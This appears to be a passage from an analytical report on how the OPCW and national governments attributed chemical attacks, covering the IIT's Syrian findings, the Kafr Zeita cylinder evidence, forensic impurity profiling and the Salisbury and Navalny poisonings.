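| Marea | 1 September 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State | 22 February 2024 |
| Kafr Zeita | 1 October 2016 | Chlorine | Syrian Arab Air Force | 21 January 2026 |

The Marea report, which blamed Islamic State, is evidence against the charge that the OPCW's members created the team to blame one government. The JIM had also blamed Islamic State for two of the six attacks it attributed. It is fairer to criticize the IIT for being slow, since its reports came between about three and more than nine years after the attacks. The 2017 vetoes explain part of the delay, because no team with this mandate was working between November 2017 and June 2019.

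### What followed from naming Syria

The IIT's finding that the Syrian air force had used sarin at Ltamenah in 2017 let states conclude that Syria had also either hidden part of its old chemical weapons programme or started a new one. Syria had joined the Convention in 2013, declared a stockpile and given it up for destruction. The Conference had already reasoned this way in 2018 from the JIM's findings. States could not have drawn this conclusion from a finding that did not identify the user. The OPCW could try to correct this second violation through declarations and inspections.

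The Executive Council acted on 9 July 2020, by 29 votes to 3 with 9 abstentions. It gave Syria 90 days to meet three demands:

- declare the facilities where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah;
- declare all the chemical weapons and production facilities it still had;
- resolve the outstanding questions about its original declaration.

The Council also ordered inspections twice a year at the airbases the IIT had identified, and warned that the Conference might restrict Syria's rights under Article XII. Syria did not meet the demands. In April 2021, nine days after the IIT's report on Saraqib, the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the OPCW's organs. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)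 notes that no member had ever received such a penalty. In November 2023 the Conference recommended collective measures, including steps to keep certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria.

These measures did not make the Assad government comply, and Syria's hidden weapons were discovered only after that government fell. In 2026 inspectors found a large undeclared cache. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that it included rockets of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Former Syrian weapons experts also gave the Secretariat information supporting its view that the Assad government had never declared the whole programme. States had concluded from the attributions that Syria was hiding weapons, and they were correct.

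It is harder to show that naming perpetrators deterred anyone. The Arms Control Association suggested in 2020 that the IIT's work could help with deterrence. But *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) quotes the director of a Syrian documentation centre, who dates the last recorded attack to 2019. The Secretariat dates that alleged incident to 19 May, a few weeks before the IIT started work and almost a year before its first report. The June 2018 vote may have had some deterrent effect, but so may the air strikes after Douma and the government's advances in the war.

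Prosecutions have been slower still. In March 2026 the International Partnership against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (2026), which France launched, reported that court proceedings over chemical weapons were under way in several of its member states. The Secretariat continues to review evidence for transfer to the UN mechanism.

### Whether attribution costs access

Syria's behaviour suggests that a guilty government may admit inspectors who don't name perpetrators but keep out those who do. The Assad government invited the FFM to Douma but never admitted the IIT. In the OPCW's *IIT Coordinator's Remarks on the First Report* (2020), the coordinator complained of having no access to Syria or its authorities "despite numerous requests". The team tried again in June 2024, offering to meet Syrian officials about Kafr Zeita wherever they liked, but the government did not engage. The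 penalties may also have reduced the OPCW's access for other work. After the 2021 suspension, Syria refused a visa to an expert on the separate team that checks its declared stockpile, which delayed that team's consultations.

But Syria had not boycotted every investigative body that could blame it. A document that the UN (2016) circulated, apparently a Syrian letter, lists material that the JIM had received, including plans of the towns in question and details of Syrian army deployments near them. Like the IIT, the JIM could blame the government, and by then it had. One difference was that Syria's ally Russia had helped create the JIM and could end it. Syria may have objected less to attribution itself than to attribution by a body its allies could not control.

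The FFM also had trouble getting access to sites, even though it named nobody. It did not visit Khan Shaykhun or the airfield from which the attack came, and could not get to Ltamenah. It relied instead on interviews and medical samples collected in a neighbouring country, and on material that other people had brought out. The Trench reports that the government also refused to let it into named military airbases. Fighting explains some of these gaps, but a government-controlled airbase is where inspectors might find evidence of who launched an attack.

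The IIT could work from outside Syria partly because other OPCW staff had been inside. Its coordinator said the FFM's reports were "crucial" to the Ltamenah investigation, as were the samples and other material the Secretariat had obtained in Syria. He added that the team had drawn no factual conclusions from Syria's refusal to cooperate. A single body with the power to name perpetrators from 2014 might never have been allowed to collect those samples. This is the best argument in the Syrian record for separating the finding of violations from attribution, although nobody can know how the government would have treated such a body.

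Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024. Two months later a member of the IIT entered Syria for the first time, as part of the Director-General's delegation, and the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, promised the FFM and the IIT unrestricted access. Team members returned in June and September 2025, and in September Syrian officials gave them documents about Kafr Zeita. Security and logistical problems kept them from visiting the site, though their experts thought little evidence would remain there after nine years. By June 2026, according to Syria's UN ambassador, OPCW inspectors had made 32 visits with the government's help and received over 60,000 pages of documents. By October, the head of the documentation centre said, the OPCW had received around 100,000 documents in total, as well as the witness lists it had requested for the IIT.

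The IIT had the same mandate before and after Assad's government fell in December 2024, so its power to name perpetrators was not by itself the reason Syria had kept its investigators out. The IIT's findings threatened Assad's government, whereas the new government gains from a detailed account of its predecessor's crimes. The new government's cooperation therefore reveals little about how a government would treat investigators who might accuse its own forces. The Assad government's conduct is better evidence of that.

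Syria is now open to inquiries into both whether chemical attacks took place and who was responsible. Since June 2025, a single OPCW office, the Office of Special Missions, has coordinated both kinds of inquiry. The OPCW must still establish that chemical weapons were used before it can identify who used them.

### The cost to consensus

Before 2018 OPCW members usually tried to settle matters without a vote, but the June decision made even the budget contentious. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that included money for the new work. The budget failed because 27 votes fell just short of two-thirds of the Council's 41 members. The Conference passed it the following month by 99 votes to 27, after Iran and Russia forced votes on three amendments. Members also had to vote to create a fund for the computer systems that the decision required.

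The dispute began before the IIT existed, however. Hart describes the Executive Council as deadlocked throughout 2017 over whether the Syrian government was responsible for chemical attacks, when the OPCW still had no power to identify perpetrators. On 13 April 2018, ten weeks before the special session, Dutch intelligence stopped Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks. The June decision led to a series of recorded votes on an existing split and gave opponents a budget line to oppose. If attribution had been kept out of the OPCW, it would have avoided some of those votes but would probably still have faced the hostility behind them.

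The number of states voting no fell as the penalties became heavier, from 24 against the power to identify perpetrators in 2018 to 15 against suspending Syria's rights in 2021, while abstentions rose from 26 to 34. The Executive Council restored those rights on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The Council acted by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report for Syria's state news agency. By then the government that the IIT had accused had been out of power for a year and a half.

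## The evidence that leads from a chemical finding to a perpetrator

The OPCW investigated both whether a chemical weapon was used in the 2016 attack on Kafr Zeita and who was responsible. The IIT published enough of its evidence for a reader to follow how it traced a damaged gas cylinder to an air force, and to see which steps rest on measurements and which on testimony.

### What the FFM established at Kafr Zeita

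In autumn 2016, rebel groups held Kafr Zeita, about 30 kilometres north of Hama, and were trying to advance on the city. In a valley outside the town, rebels used caves as command posts and doctors ran an underground hospital. According to the OPCW's report on the FFM investigation, media reports on 2 October described two "barrels" of toxic gas near the hospital and about 20 people with breathing difficulties.

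The FFM's main physical evidence was a yellow industrial cylinder, which it did not receive until 12 April 2017. The FFM connected the cylinder to the attack through witness accounts and the metadata of digital evidence. Many people had also fallen ill at the same time and place, with symptoms typical of a gas that irritates the eyes and lungs. The OPCW (2022) announced that someone had used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon, but the FFM described what came out of it only as a toxic irritant.

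The FFM named no perpetrator, but it did report witness accounts. According to The New Arab's *Chlorine used on Syrian rebel area in 2016* (2022), witnesses said a helicopter had dropped at least one object shortly before the incident. Anyone who believed them could rule out the rebels, who had no aircraft. But the FFM concluded only that the cylinder had "ruptured as a result of mechanical force", which could mean a fall from a helicopter or several other things.

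### How the IIT tested the rival explanations

The IIT investigated from March 2024 to December 2025. It reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, 12 of which it had taken from the cylinder itself. It also hired nine outside experts who had not worked on the case before. The OPCW's report on the investigation lists four scenarios that the team tried to tell apart:

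- someone released a real chemical and planted a cylinder from an earlier attack, to blame one side in the war;
- nobody released a chemical, and someone planted an empty commercial cylinder and filmed people pretending to be ill;
- an aircraft dropped a chemical weapon;
- someone fired or released a chemical in another way.

The chemical findings were strong evidence that the cylinder had not been empty. Chlorine leaves chloride in rust, and two laboratories found a high concentration of chloride inside the cylinder, as expected if it had stored chlorine. On the outside, the rust on the neck contained about seven times as much chloride as the rust on the body, which suggests that the gas escaped from the top. The IIT also commissioned research into how chlorine affects the type of paint on the cylinder. The chemists identified a chlorinated fatty acid as a marker of chlorine exposure, and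 a laboratory found 21 times as much of it near the neck as on the body.

Bleach can also produce that marker, so someone could still have used it to forge the evidence. The remains of the cylinder's brass valve made this much less plausible. Brass is a yellow alloy of copper and zinc, but the broken surface is red-brown in photographs from the morning after the attack. A forensic laboratory found that the surface had lost nearly all its zinc and was about 95 per cent copper, compared with 62 per cent in the metal underneath. When the laboratory tried to reproduce the colour on fresh brass, chlorine gas turned the metal red-brown within 30 minutes. Bleach turned it black-green, and hydrochloric acid produced only slight browning after a day.

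The colour also gave a rough date for the exposure. After the 2018 chlorine attack at Saraqib, the brass on a similar cylinder was red-brown within 12 hours, but two weeks later a layer of corrosion had covered it. The Kafr Zeita valve had therefore probably been exposed to chlorine at most a few days before the photograph. The IIT knew of no other reported chlorine attack nearby in that period from which a forger could have taken a used cylinder. A comparison with one other cylinder cannot date the exposure precisely, but it counts against the cylinder having come from an attack months earlier.

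This chemistry does not rule out that someone carried a full cylinder into the valley and broke it open. The IIT relied on the damage to the cylinder to rule that out. The nose had bulged, as happens when a vessel full of liquefied gas hits the ground nose first. A ballistics expert's simulations reproduced the bulge at an impact speed of 120 metres per second. The valley sides are 20 to 30 metres high, and an object that falls 30 metres reaches about 24 metres per second, so nobody could have caused the damage by pushing the cylinder over the edge. The FFM had found no trace of explosives on the cylinder. Its base showed no sign of a rocket motor, and a gun large enough to fire it would have needed a barrel at least five times the calibre of modern field artillery.

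The IIT's last argument against staging concerned the weapon's design. Photographs from the impact site show part of a metal cradle with a stabilising fin. As far as the IIT knew, nobody had documented this design before, but the Syrian air force later used it at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma. A forger who wanted to frame the government in 2016 would have copied a weapon it was already known to use, and could hardly have guessed which design it would use later. This is a good argument, but it depends on the IIT's own earlier findings about those three attacks, so it will not convince somebody who believes that rebels staged them all.

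### From an aircraft to an air force

Once the IIT had concluded that the cylinder fell from an aircraft, the only plausible suspects were the Syrian and Russian air forces, which had exclusive control of the airspace over Kafr Zeita.

A trajectory expert simulated more than 40,000 drops to find which would match the damage. The cylinder could have fallen from a slow helicopter above 800 metres, a fast helicopter above 550 metres, or an aeroplane no higher than 150 metres. The aeroplane would have needed to fly unusually slowly, and in a direction that did not fit the flight paths witnesses described. Twenty witnesses said they had seen or heard a helicopter. The cradle's straps also looked too weak to hold the cylinder underneath an aircraft, so the crew had probably pushed it out of a cargo bay. The IIT concluded that the helicopter was an Mi-8/17, a transport model large enough to carry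 the cylinder inside.

The team then looked for the helicopter's base. Thirteen airbases were within range. Rebels held six of them, and the IIT ruled out Aleppo's airport because it was too close to the front line and too far from Kafr Zeita. Satellite images showed Mi-8/17s at only four of the remaining six. The IIT chose Hama, 34 kilometres from Kafr Zeita, based on witness statements and advice from former pilots and military experts. The witnesses included at least five "spotters", who tracked aircraft and pilots' radio traffic to warn people of air raids.

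The evidence is thinnest at this point. In September 2025 Syria's new authorities gave the IIT flight records for Hama on the day of the attack, and they do not show an Mi-8/17 taking off at the relevant time. Experts told the IIT that the air force might well have kept a chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, but a record of the flight would have been strong confirmation, so its absence should reduce confidence at least slightly. The IIT also received recordings said to be of the pilot talking to Hama's flight control, but could not authenticate them.

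Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria in 2016. The IIT had no information that anyone but the Syrian air force had operated this one, and documents and at least one witness indicated that the air force had put several of the Hama helicopters under the Tiger Forces. The JIM and the IIT had also already blamed Syrian government forces for six other chlorine attacks by helicopter. Together this evidence amounts to reasonable grounds, but the evidence that an aircraft dropped the cylinder is considerably stronger than the evidence about whose aircraft it was.

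### What the Ltamenah sarin revealed about its maker

Chlorine is a common industrial product, so finding it at Kafr Zeita did little to identify who used it. The cylinder's markings include the brand name of Norinco, a Chinese company, but do not indicate who had the cylinder in 2016.

Sarin, a nerve agent, is much harder to make, and each batch contains traces of its production that chemical forensics can use. No chemical is completely pure. A sample also contains leftover ingredients, reaction by-products and sometimes additives, which together form its impurity profile. Chemists can compare the profiles of two samples to see whether they have a common source, compare a finished agent with a suspected ingredient, or work out the production method.

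OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), the report of a working group of 17 experts, describes how investigators applied this to sarin in Syria. Its clearest account concerns the attack on Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Chemists can make sarin by combining isopropyl alcohol with methylphosphonyl difluoride (DF). The JIM concluded that the makers of the Khan Shaykhun sarin had used this method, with hexamine as an additive. The samples contained three distinctive impurities: hexafluorophosphate, isopropyl phosphates and isopropyl phosphorofluoridates. The same three were in DF that an OPCW-UN mission collected in 2014 while removing Syria's declared stockpile for destruction. Impurities in an ingredient can survive into the finished agent, so the match strongly indicated that the sarin's makers had used DF from the government's stockpile.

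The IIT used the same approach for the sarin attacks on Ltamenah on 24 and 30 March 2017, just before the Khan Shaykhun attack. It identified specific impurities and unreacted ingredients in the sarin, and matched it to sarin that Syria had developed in its weapons programme. The chemical profile of the Ltamenah sarin also resembled that of the Khan Shaykhun samples.

A match between impurity profiles is evidence that two materials have a common origin, but it doesn't show who used them, because stolen sarin would also match. Two laboratories that follow the same recipe under the same conditions can also produce very similar impurities, so analysts need independent samples made by that method to learn how much profiles normally vary.

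At Ltamenah, the IIT had other evidence linking the sarin's maker to its user. The OPCW's report on the attacks concludes that Su-22 military aircraft of the air force's 50th Brigade took off from Shayrat airbase and dropped the sarin in M4000 aerial bombs. Anyone who had stolen the sarin from the government would also have needed aerial bombs and a military jet to carry out the attacks this way.

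### How far chemical forensics had developed by 2026

The working group met from January 2024 to December 2025 and published its report in April 2026. It concluded that chemical forensics had already made a valuable contribution in Syria and that many of the necessary skills exist in the OPCW's network of laboratories. In laboratory studies, researchers had distinguished six ways of making the nerve agent VR and eleven ways of making sulphur mustard. But published research on chemical weapons is sparse compared with the work on illegal drugs, where police laboratories routinely compare large numbers of seized samples.

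The shortage of reference samples is the most serious limitation for attribution. The working group wrote that no known method can link a chemical weapon to a particular production facility without specific reference samples. The Syrian sarin cases were unusual because Syria had handed over its stockpile three years before the attacks and the OPCW had kept samples of it. A government that has never declared chemical weapons will not have supplied such samples. Other states could share data from their defence laboratories, but many hesitate because information on how to recognise a production method could help someone copy it.

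Samples also become harder to match the longer investigators wait to take them, because nerve agents and many of their impurities are highly reactive and break down in heat and humidity. Chemists can sometimes compare isotope ratios (the proportions of heavier and lighter atoms of the same element) in what remains, but few of the OPCW's laboratories have much capacity for this.

The working group also distinguished between identifying a chemical and tracing its source. To confirm that a sample contains sarin, OPCW laboratories normally use two independent methods and compare the result with a known standard, which gives a yes-or-no answer. Concluding where the sarin came from requires interpretation, and the working group wants laboratories to report such conclusions with a level of confidence, but they do not yet have a good way to calculate it. Experts in other forensic fields often use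 a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the evidence is if two samples share a source than if they do not. No directly comparable method exists for chemical weapons. An investigator may therefore be almost certain that a chemical is sarin but have to rely on an expert's judgment of how confidently to connect it to a government.

The group made 19 recommendations, including a database of impurity profiles and common rules for reporting results. It also described an exercise called Icarus, in which 14 laboratories are trying to match 19 unknown samples of a harmless substitute to their sources. The exercise is due to end in 2026 and should give a better idea of how often laboratories match samples correctly.

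### Means, motive and capability at Marea

A failed match can also be useful. On 1 September 2015, somebody attacked the town of Marea with sulphur mustard while Islamic State was trying to capture it. The IIT judged it extremely unlikely that the mustard had come from a state stockpile, despite a theory that an armed group had seized it from the Syrian government. The impurities showed that the makers had used an improvised version of the Levinstein process, while the government's mustard had the profile of the Meyer process. The Marea mustard was also black, a sign that its makers had been short of ethylene, one of the ingredients.

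This ruled out one source but did not identify the attacker. The IIT named Islamic State partly by elimination. It concluded that artillery had fired the mustard from territory the group controlled, and that nobody else had the means, motive and capability to carry out the attack.

An argument by elimination can be no more reliable than its list of suspects. Capability is the most informative element when few suspects have it. At Kafr Zeita, the IIT narrowed its inquiry most by learning that only two air forces could have dropped a cylinder from several hundred metres.

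Motive is much weaker evidence in cases like these, because it does little to distinguish a real attack from a staged one when both sides stand to gain. The Assad government had argued that using chemical weapons in an open valley like the one at Kafr Zeita would have been militarily futile. But the cylinder landed beside two ventilation openings of a cave system that rebels were using, and chlorine sinks because it is about two and a half times as heavy as air. The government also had an offensive to stop. The rebels, however, had a motive to stage an attack, since it would bring international condemnation on the government.

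### Why naming is never more certain than occurrence

A simple rule of probability connects the two findings. If A is the suspect, then:

P(A did it) = P(the act occurred) × P(A did it, given that it occurred)

A cannot have carried out an attack that never took place, so the probability that A did it cannot be higher than the probability that the attack occurred.

Suppose investigators are 95 per cent sure that a chemical attack took place and 85 per cent sure that, if it did, A was responsible. The probability that A carried out an attack is then 0.95 × 0.85, or about 0.81. If they publish only conclusions that are at least 90 per cent certain, they can announce that an attack occurred but cannot name A. To name A, they would have to be about 95 per cent sure that A was responsible if the attack took place.

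Each added detail lowers the probability further. If the same investigators are 80 per cent sure that a certain general gave the order, assuming A was responsible, the probability of the whole account falls to about 0.65. The OPCW does not put a number on "reasonable grounds", but the same reasoning explains how the IIT could name an air force but not the officer who gave the order.

### Why staging ties the two findings together

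Separate teams can estimate the two probabilities in the formula, that an attack occurred and that A was responsible if it did. Multiplying their estimates works only if each team uses all the evidence relevant to its question. When an attack may have been staged, some of the most important evidence is relevant to both.

Suppose investigators consider three explanations before examining the cylinder: a government helicopter dropped it (probability 0.60), rebels released real chlorine to frame the government (0.10), or rebels faked the scene without gas (0.30). The probability that somebody used a chemical weapon is then 0.70, since releasing real chlorine to frame the government also counts as use.

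Suppose investigators find traces of chlorine gas. The chance of finding them is 90 per cent if anyone released gas and 5 per cent otherwise. Or suppose they find damage from a high-speed impact. The chance of finding this is 90 per cent if a helicopter dropped the cylinder and 3 per cent if rebels staged the scene in either way. The table shows how each finding alone would change the probabilities. All the numbers are invented.

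| Evidence | Chemical weapon used | Government responsible, if one was used | Government responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Traces of chlorine | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Impact damage | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The chlorine traces make it nearly certain that an attack took place, but they don't help identify who carried it out. The probability in the middle column stays at 0.86 because chlorine used by rebels would leave the same traces as chlorine used by the government. The brass valve at Kafr Zeita was the same kind of evidence. With a threshold of 0.9, the investigators could confirm the attack but not name the government as the perpetrator.

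The impact damage involves no chemistry, but it is equally strong evidence that an attack took place, and it also nearly settles who was responsible. A team that ignored the damage because it pointed to a culprit would discard some of its best evidence that an attack had happened. The FFM ran into this difficulty at Douma.

The team that names the perpetrator also depends on the earlier finding that an attack occurred. If it accepted that finding without testing it, it would treat a probability as a certainty and overstate its case. The IIT avoided this at Kafr Zeita by testing the theory that nobody had released any gas.

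However, the two reports do not independently confirm each other. Both teams relied on the same cylinder, and the IIT considered 29 witness statements that the FFM had collected. The cylinder had also been outside the OPCW's custody for more than six months. If somebody had tampered with it during that time, both findings could be wrong for the same reason. The photographs from the morning after the attack are the best safeguard against this, because they already show the damage, the corrosion and the red-brown brass.

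### What caused the nine-year delay

The OPCW identified a perpetrator at Kafr Zeita nine years and almost four months after the attack.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2016 to 31 January 2022 | 5 years 4 months | The FFM investigated and reported that a chemical weapon had been used |
| February 2022 to March 2024 | About 2 years | The case waited for the IIT |
| March 2024 to 21 January 2026 | About 1 year 10 months | The IIT investigated and named the Syrian air force |

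More than half of the delay came before the finding that a violation had occurred. The FFM received the cylinder within seven months of the attack, but in 2021 it was still considering whether a site visit would be worthwhile. This was probably partly because it had dozens of other alleged attacks to examine.

The IIT could not choose Kafr Zeita until the FFM had reported on it, so the incident was not on the list the IIT drew up in 2019. The IIT was then busy with Douma and Marea, and began work on Kafr Zeita the month after it published its Marea report. Almost four years also passed between the FFM's finding on Douma and the IIT's.

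Syria's refusal to cooperate made the investigation harder, but more of the delay came from the rule that one team must finish before the other can begin, and from the queue of cases at each stage. The OPCW had the most important physical evidence in storage from April 2017. The IIT took its samples from the cylinder in October 2024, before Assad fell, and the flight records it later received from the new government did not show the attack.

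The delay weakened some evidence. Witnesses struggled to remember details, and by 2021 the underground hospital was in ruins. Other evidence became more useful with time. In 2016, nobody could have recognised the cylinder's cradle as a standard Syrian design, because the later attacks had not yet happened. Chlorine also leaves lasting marks on steel, paint and brass. If the weapon had been a nerve agent, the impurities that investigators needed to trace its source could have broken down in the years before anyone took samples.

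## Cases where the OPCW confirmed the poison and states named the culprit

The IIT can investigate only in Syria. When a government elsewhere suspects a chemical attack, it can ask the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, in which experts identify the chemical but not who used it. Britain, Germany and Ukraine have all requested such visits since 2018, and all three have blamed Russia using evidence that the OPCW did not assess. If governments can identify the culprit well enough themselves, an international body has less reason to do so.

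### What a technical assistance visit can establish

Under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Secretariat evaluates chemicals for members that ask for help. The government that asks controls much of how the evaluation is done. In Salisbury in 2018, British officials let OPCW experts take their own samples from patients and contaminated sites. In Berlin in 2020, German officials let the team sample only one patient and gave it no other information. In Ukraine, local investigators collected the samples and gave them to the OPCW.

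The Director-General selects the laboratories, so the government does not control the analysis. A government could still choose which samples to provide, so the OPCW also examines how they were collected and who has held them since.

The requesting government also helps decide what becomes public. According to the OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*, the Secretariat released a summary of its results because Germany asked it to. Germany's original letter of request stayed classified for eleven months, until Germany agreed to its release.

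A visit team can report which chemical was in the samples and whether a patient had absorbed it. UNITED24 Media's *International observers confirm first evidence of Russia using banned tear gas* noted that, after the first visit to Ukraine, the OPCW made clear its report did not seek to determine where the chemical came from. A visit therefore establishes less than an FFM finding of use in Syria.

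### The nerve agent in Salisbury and Amesbury

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England. Skripal had been an officer in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. A Russian court had convicted him of treason, and he had moved to Britain after a prisoner exchange in 2010. Nick Bailey, a police officer who went to Skripal's house, also became seriously ill.

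OPCW experts took blood from all three patients and collected samples at places that might still be contaminated. They also obtained portions of the British authorities' samples to check Britain's analysis. On 12 April, the OPCW Secretariat's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but left its name and structure to a classified report that all member states could read. Arms Control Today's *Novichok Used in Russia, OPCW Finds* (2020) later identified the agent as A-234, one of the Novichok nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret.

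According to the public summary, the chemical contained almost no impurities. This suggested a well-equipped maker, but it also left forensic chemists little evidence for tracing the source.

On 30 June Dawn Sturgess and her partner, Charlie Rowley, fell ill in Amesbury, about seven miles from Salisbury. Rowley had found what looked like a boxed bottle of perfume, and Sturgess had sprayed it on her wrists. She died on 8 July. OPCW experts returned and sampled the bottle. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) for Amesbury put the agent's purity at 97 to 98 per cent and confirmed that it was the same chemical as in Salisbury.

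The OPCW could not tell whether both samples came from the same batch because nobody knew how the bottle had been stored, and moisture and weather had affected the Salisbury samples. A British government laboratory at Porton Down later studied the question for longer and concluded that a single batch was highly likely, so the best chemical evidence connecting the two poisonings came from the government making the accusation.

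### How Britain made its case against Russia

Britain blamed Russia within days of the Salisbury attack. Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025) reports that 28 countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats in response. Most of those governments announced the expulsions in late March, about two weeks before the OPCW published its results.

The British case combined intelligence with police work. On 13 April, the day after the OPCW's summary appeared, the national security adviser, Sir Mark Sedwill, set out some of the intelligence in a letter to NATO's secretary-general. He wrote that Russia had continued to produce and stockpile small quantities of Novichoks in the 2000s and had studied ways of delivering nerve agents, including on door handles, and that the GRU had targeted Yulia Skripal's email accounts since 2013.

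Detectives used camera footage and other records to trace the movements of three men they believed to be GRU officers. Two of them, who used the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, went to Skripal's neighbourhood four times in two days and flew to Moscow on the evening of the attack. They told the Russian channel RT that they had visited Salisbury as tourists. Prosecutors have charged all three men, but Russia refuses to extradite them.

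A public inquiry chaired by Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge, later tested this evidence. He heard 40 witnesses in open session between October and December 2024 and examined secret material in closed hearings. *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* (Hughes, 2025) uses "sure" only for facts established beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than the IIT's reasonable grounds. Hughes was sure that Russia had made the Novichok, that Petrov and Boshirov had put it on Skripal's front door handle, and that they had left the bottle behind. Like the IIT, he had no power to decide anyone's criminal or civil liability.

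Hughes also considered whether Britain had staged the attack to discredit Russia. He saw no reason why British plotters would leave a bottle of nerve agent where it might kill many members of the public, or wait four months for someone like Rowley to reveal it. This argument is strong and does not depend on secret evidence.

Hughes's most far-reaching conclusion was that President Vladimir Putin must have approved the operation. No public document records such an order. Hughes inferred it from the tight restrictions on access to Novichok, the presidential pardon Skripal had received, and a senior British diplomat's evidence that Russian officials would not risk an assassination abroad without approval from above. The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than the evidence against the two men. By contrast, the IIT did not name whoever gave the order at Kafr Zeita.

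Hughes addressed some of these matters further in a closed section of his report. He said that no conclusion in the open part was inconsistent with the secret evidence he had accepted, but readers cannot check this. The National Archives' *Records of the Dawn Sturgess (Lord Hughes) Independent Inquiry* states that the closed evidence remains classified and is held by the Home Office. Russia took no part in the inquiry, so nobody argued its side in the hearings. Russia has always denied involvement and describes the accusations as anti-Russian propaganda, according to a Reuters story in Gulf Daily News.

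Newswav's *Novichok victim's family call for change as they criticise inquiry report* recounts that after the inquiry reported in December 2025, Britain sanctioned the entire GRU and 11 people it linked to hostile Russian activity, and summoned the Russian ambassador. A judge's finding about who was responsible came seven years and nine months after the Salisbury attack. The IIT took less time than that to reach its findings on Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma.

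### The poisoning of Alexei Navalny in 2020

On 20 August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. The pilots landed in Omsk, where doctors treated him for two days before his family and supporters got him transferred to Berlin. An OPCW team arrived there on 5 September, the day after Germany asked for help. The team watched hospital staff take blood and urine, and kept the samples in its custody. After a request from Germany on 11 September, the OPCW Laboratory sent the samples to two designated laboratories.

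The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) reported that Navalny had absorbed a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks enzymes the nervous system needs. Its traces in his body resembled those of two groups of chemicals that member states had added to the Convention's lists after Salisbury. The agent itself was not listed, but the Convention's purpose-based ban still covered it.

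The word "Novichok" does not appear in the OPCW's summary. A German government spokesman used the word and said the OPCW's results agreed with those of laboratories in Germany, Sweden and France, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Chemical watchdog confirms Navalny poisoned with Soviet-era nerve agent*. The OPCW also did not say who had poisoned Navalny, or where.

Governments differed in how directly they accused Russia. Germany's ambassador told the Executive Council that it was up to Russia to explain how somebody came to use a nerve agent "against a Russian citizen on Russian soil" (Associated Press, 2020). That November, 56 of the OPCW's 193 members condemned the poisoning and called on Russia to disclose the circumstances, according to Meduza's *OPCW member countries urge Russia to disclose information on Navalny's poisoning* (2020). Two UN special rapporteurs went further in June 2021,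 concluding that Russia was responsible for an attempted murder.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's failure to investigate Navalny's poisoning properly was a breach, whoever had poisoned him. It did not decide who was responsible. Hughes cites the judgment for the history of the case and declines to make findings of his own about it.

Russia denied that its doctors had found any toxic substance in Navalny. Its foreign ministry called the OPCW's results part of a "pre-planned conspiracy scenario" and suggested that the designated laboratories had ties to Western military structures, as Sputnik (2020) reported. As in Douma, the OPCW's chemical findings were attacked even though it had named no culprit.

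Russia's mission to the OPCW (2022) also protested that Germany, France and Sweden would not provide details of their findings, and that the Secretariat referred Russia back to Germany for permission. This complaint has some merit. After Salisbury, every member, including Russia, could read the full classified report. For Navalny, Germany asked the OPCW to circulate only the summary, which did not identify the traces. Withholding that detail may have protected sensitive information about an unlisted nerve agent, but it also kept the accused state from checking the analysis.

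In October 2020 Russia asked for a technical assistance visit of its own. The Director-General replied that experts could come at short notice if Navalny agreed to let them see his medical file and the samples Russia held. The OPCW had also obtained his consent in Berlin. A year later, Russia's mission to the OPCW (2021) objected that the Secretariat had never fulfilled the request and tried to have passages removed from the OPCW's annual report.

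### What Article IX requests achieved

Article IX of the Convention lets members formally question one another. Under paragraph 2, a state can question another state directly, and that state has ten days to answer. Under paragraph 4, it can go through the Executive Council. If the answers do not satisfy it, the state can seek further clarification and then an investigation by a group of experts. After 60 days it can call for special sessions of the Council and, if necessary, of the full membership, according to The Moscow Times' *West Pushes Russia for Answers on Navalny Poisoning*. Article IX also allows an on-site inspection that the suspected state must accept, but no member has ever used this provision.

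Both sides questioned each other directly about Navalny's poisoning. Russia began in September 2020 by demanding all of Germany's test results and samples (Interfax, *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*). In October 2021, 45 states led by Britain asked Russia to explain how it had handled the poisoning (Quinn, 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Russia sent questions to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden the same week, then circulated its *Assessment of the Responses of the United Kingdom, Germany, France, and Sweden* (2021).

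Article IX obliged each side to reply, but the exchange did not resolve the main dispute. The Western states wanted to know what Russia had done about a poisoning, while Russia wanted proof that one had occurred. No neutral body was assigned to judge whether either side's answers were adequate.

### Epibatidine and Navalny's death in prison

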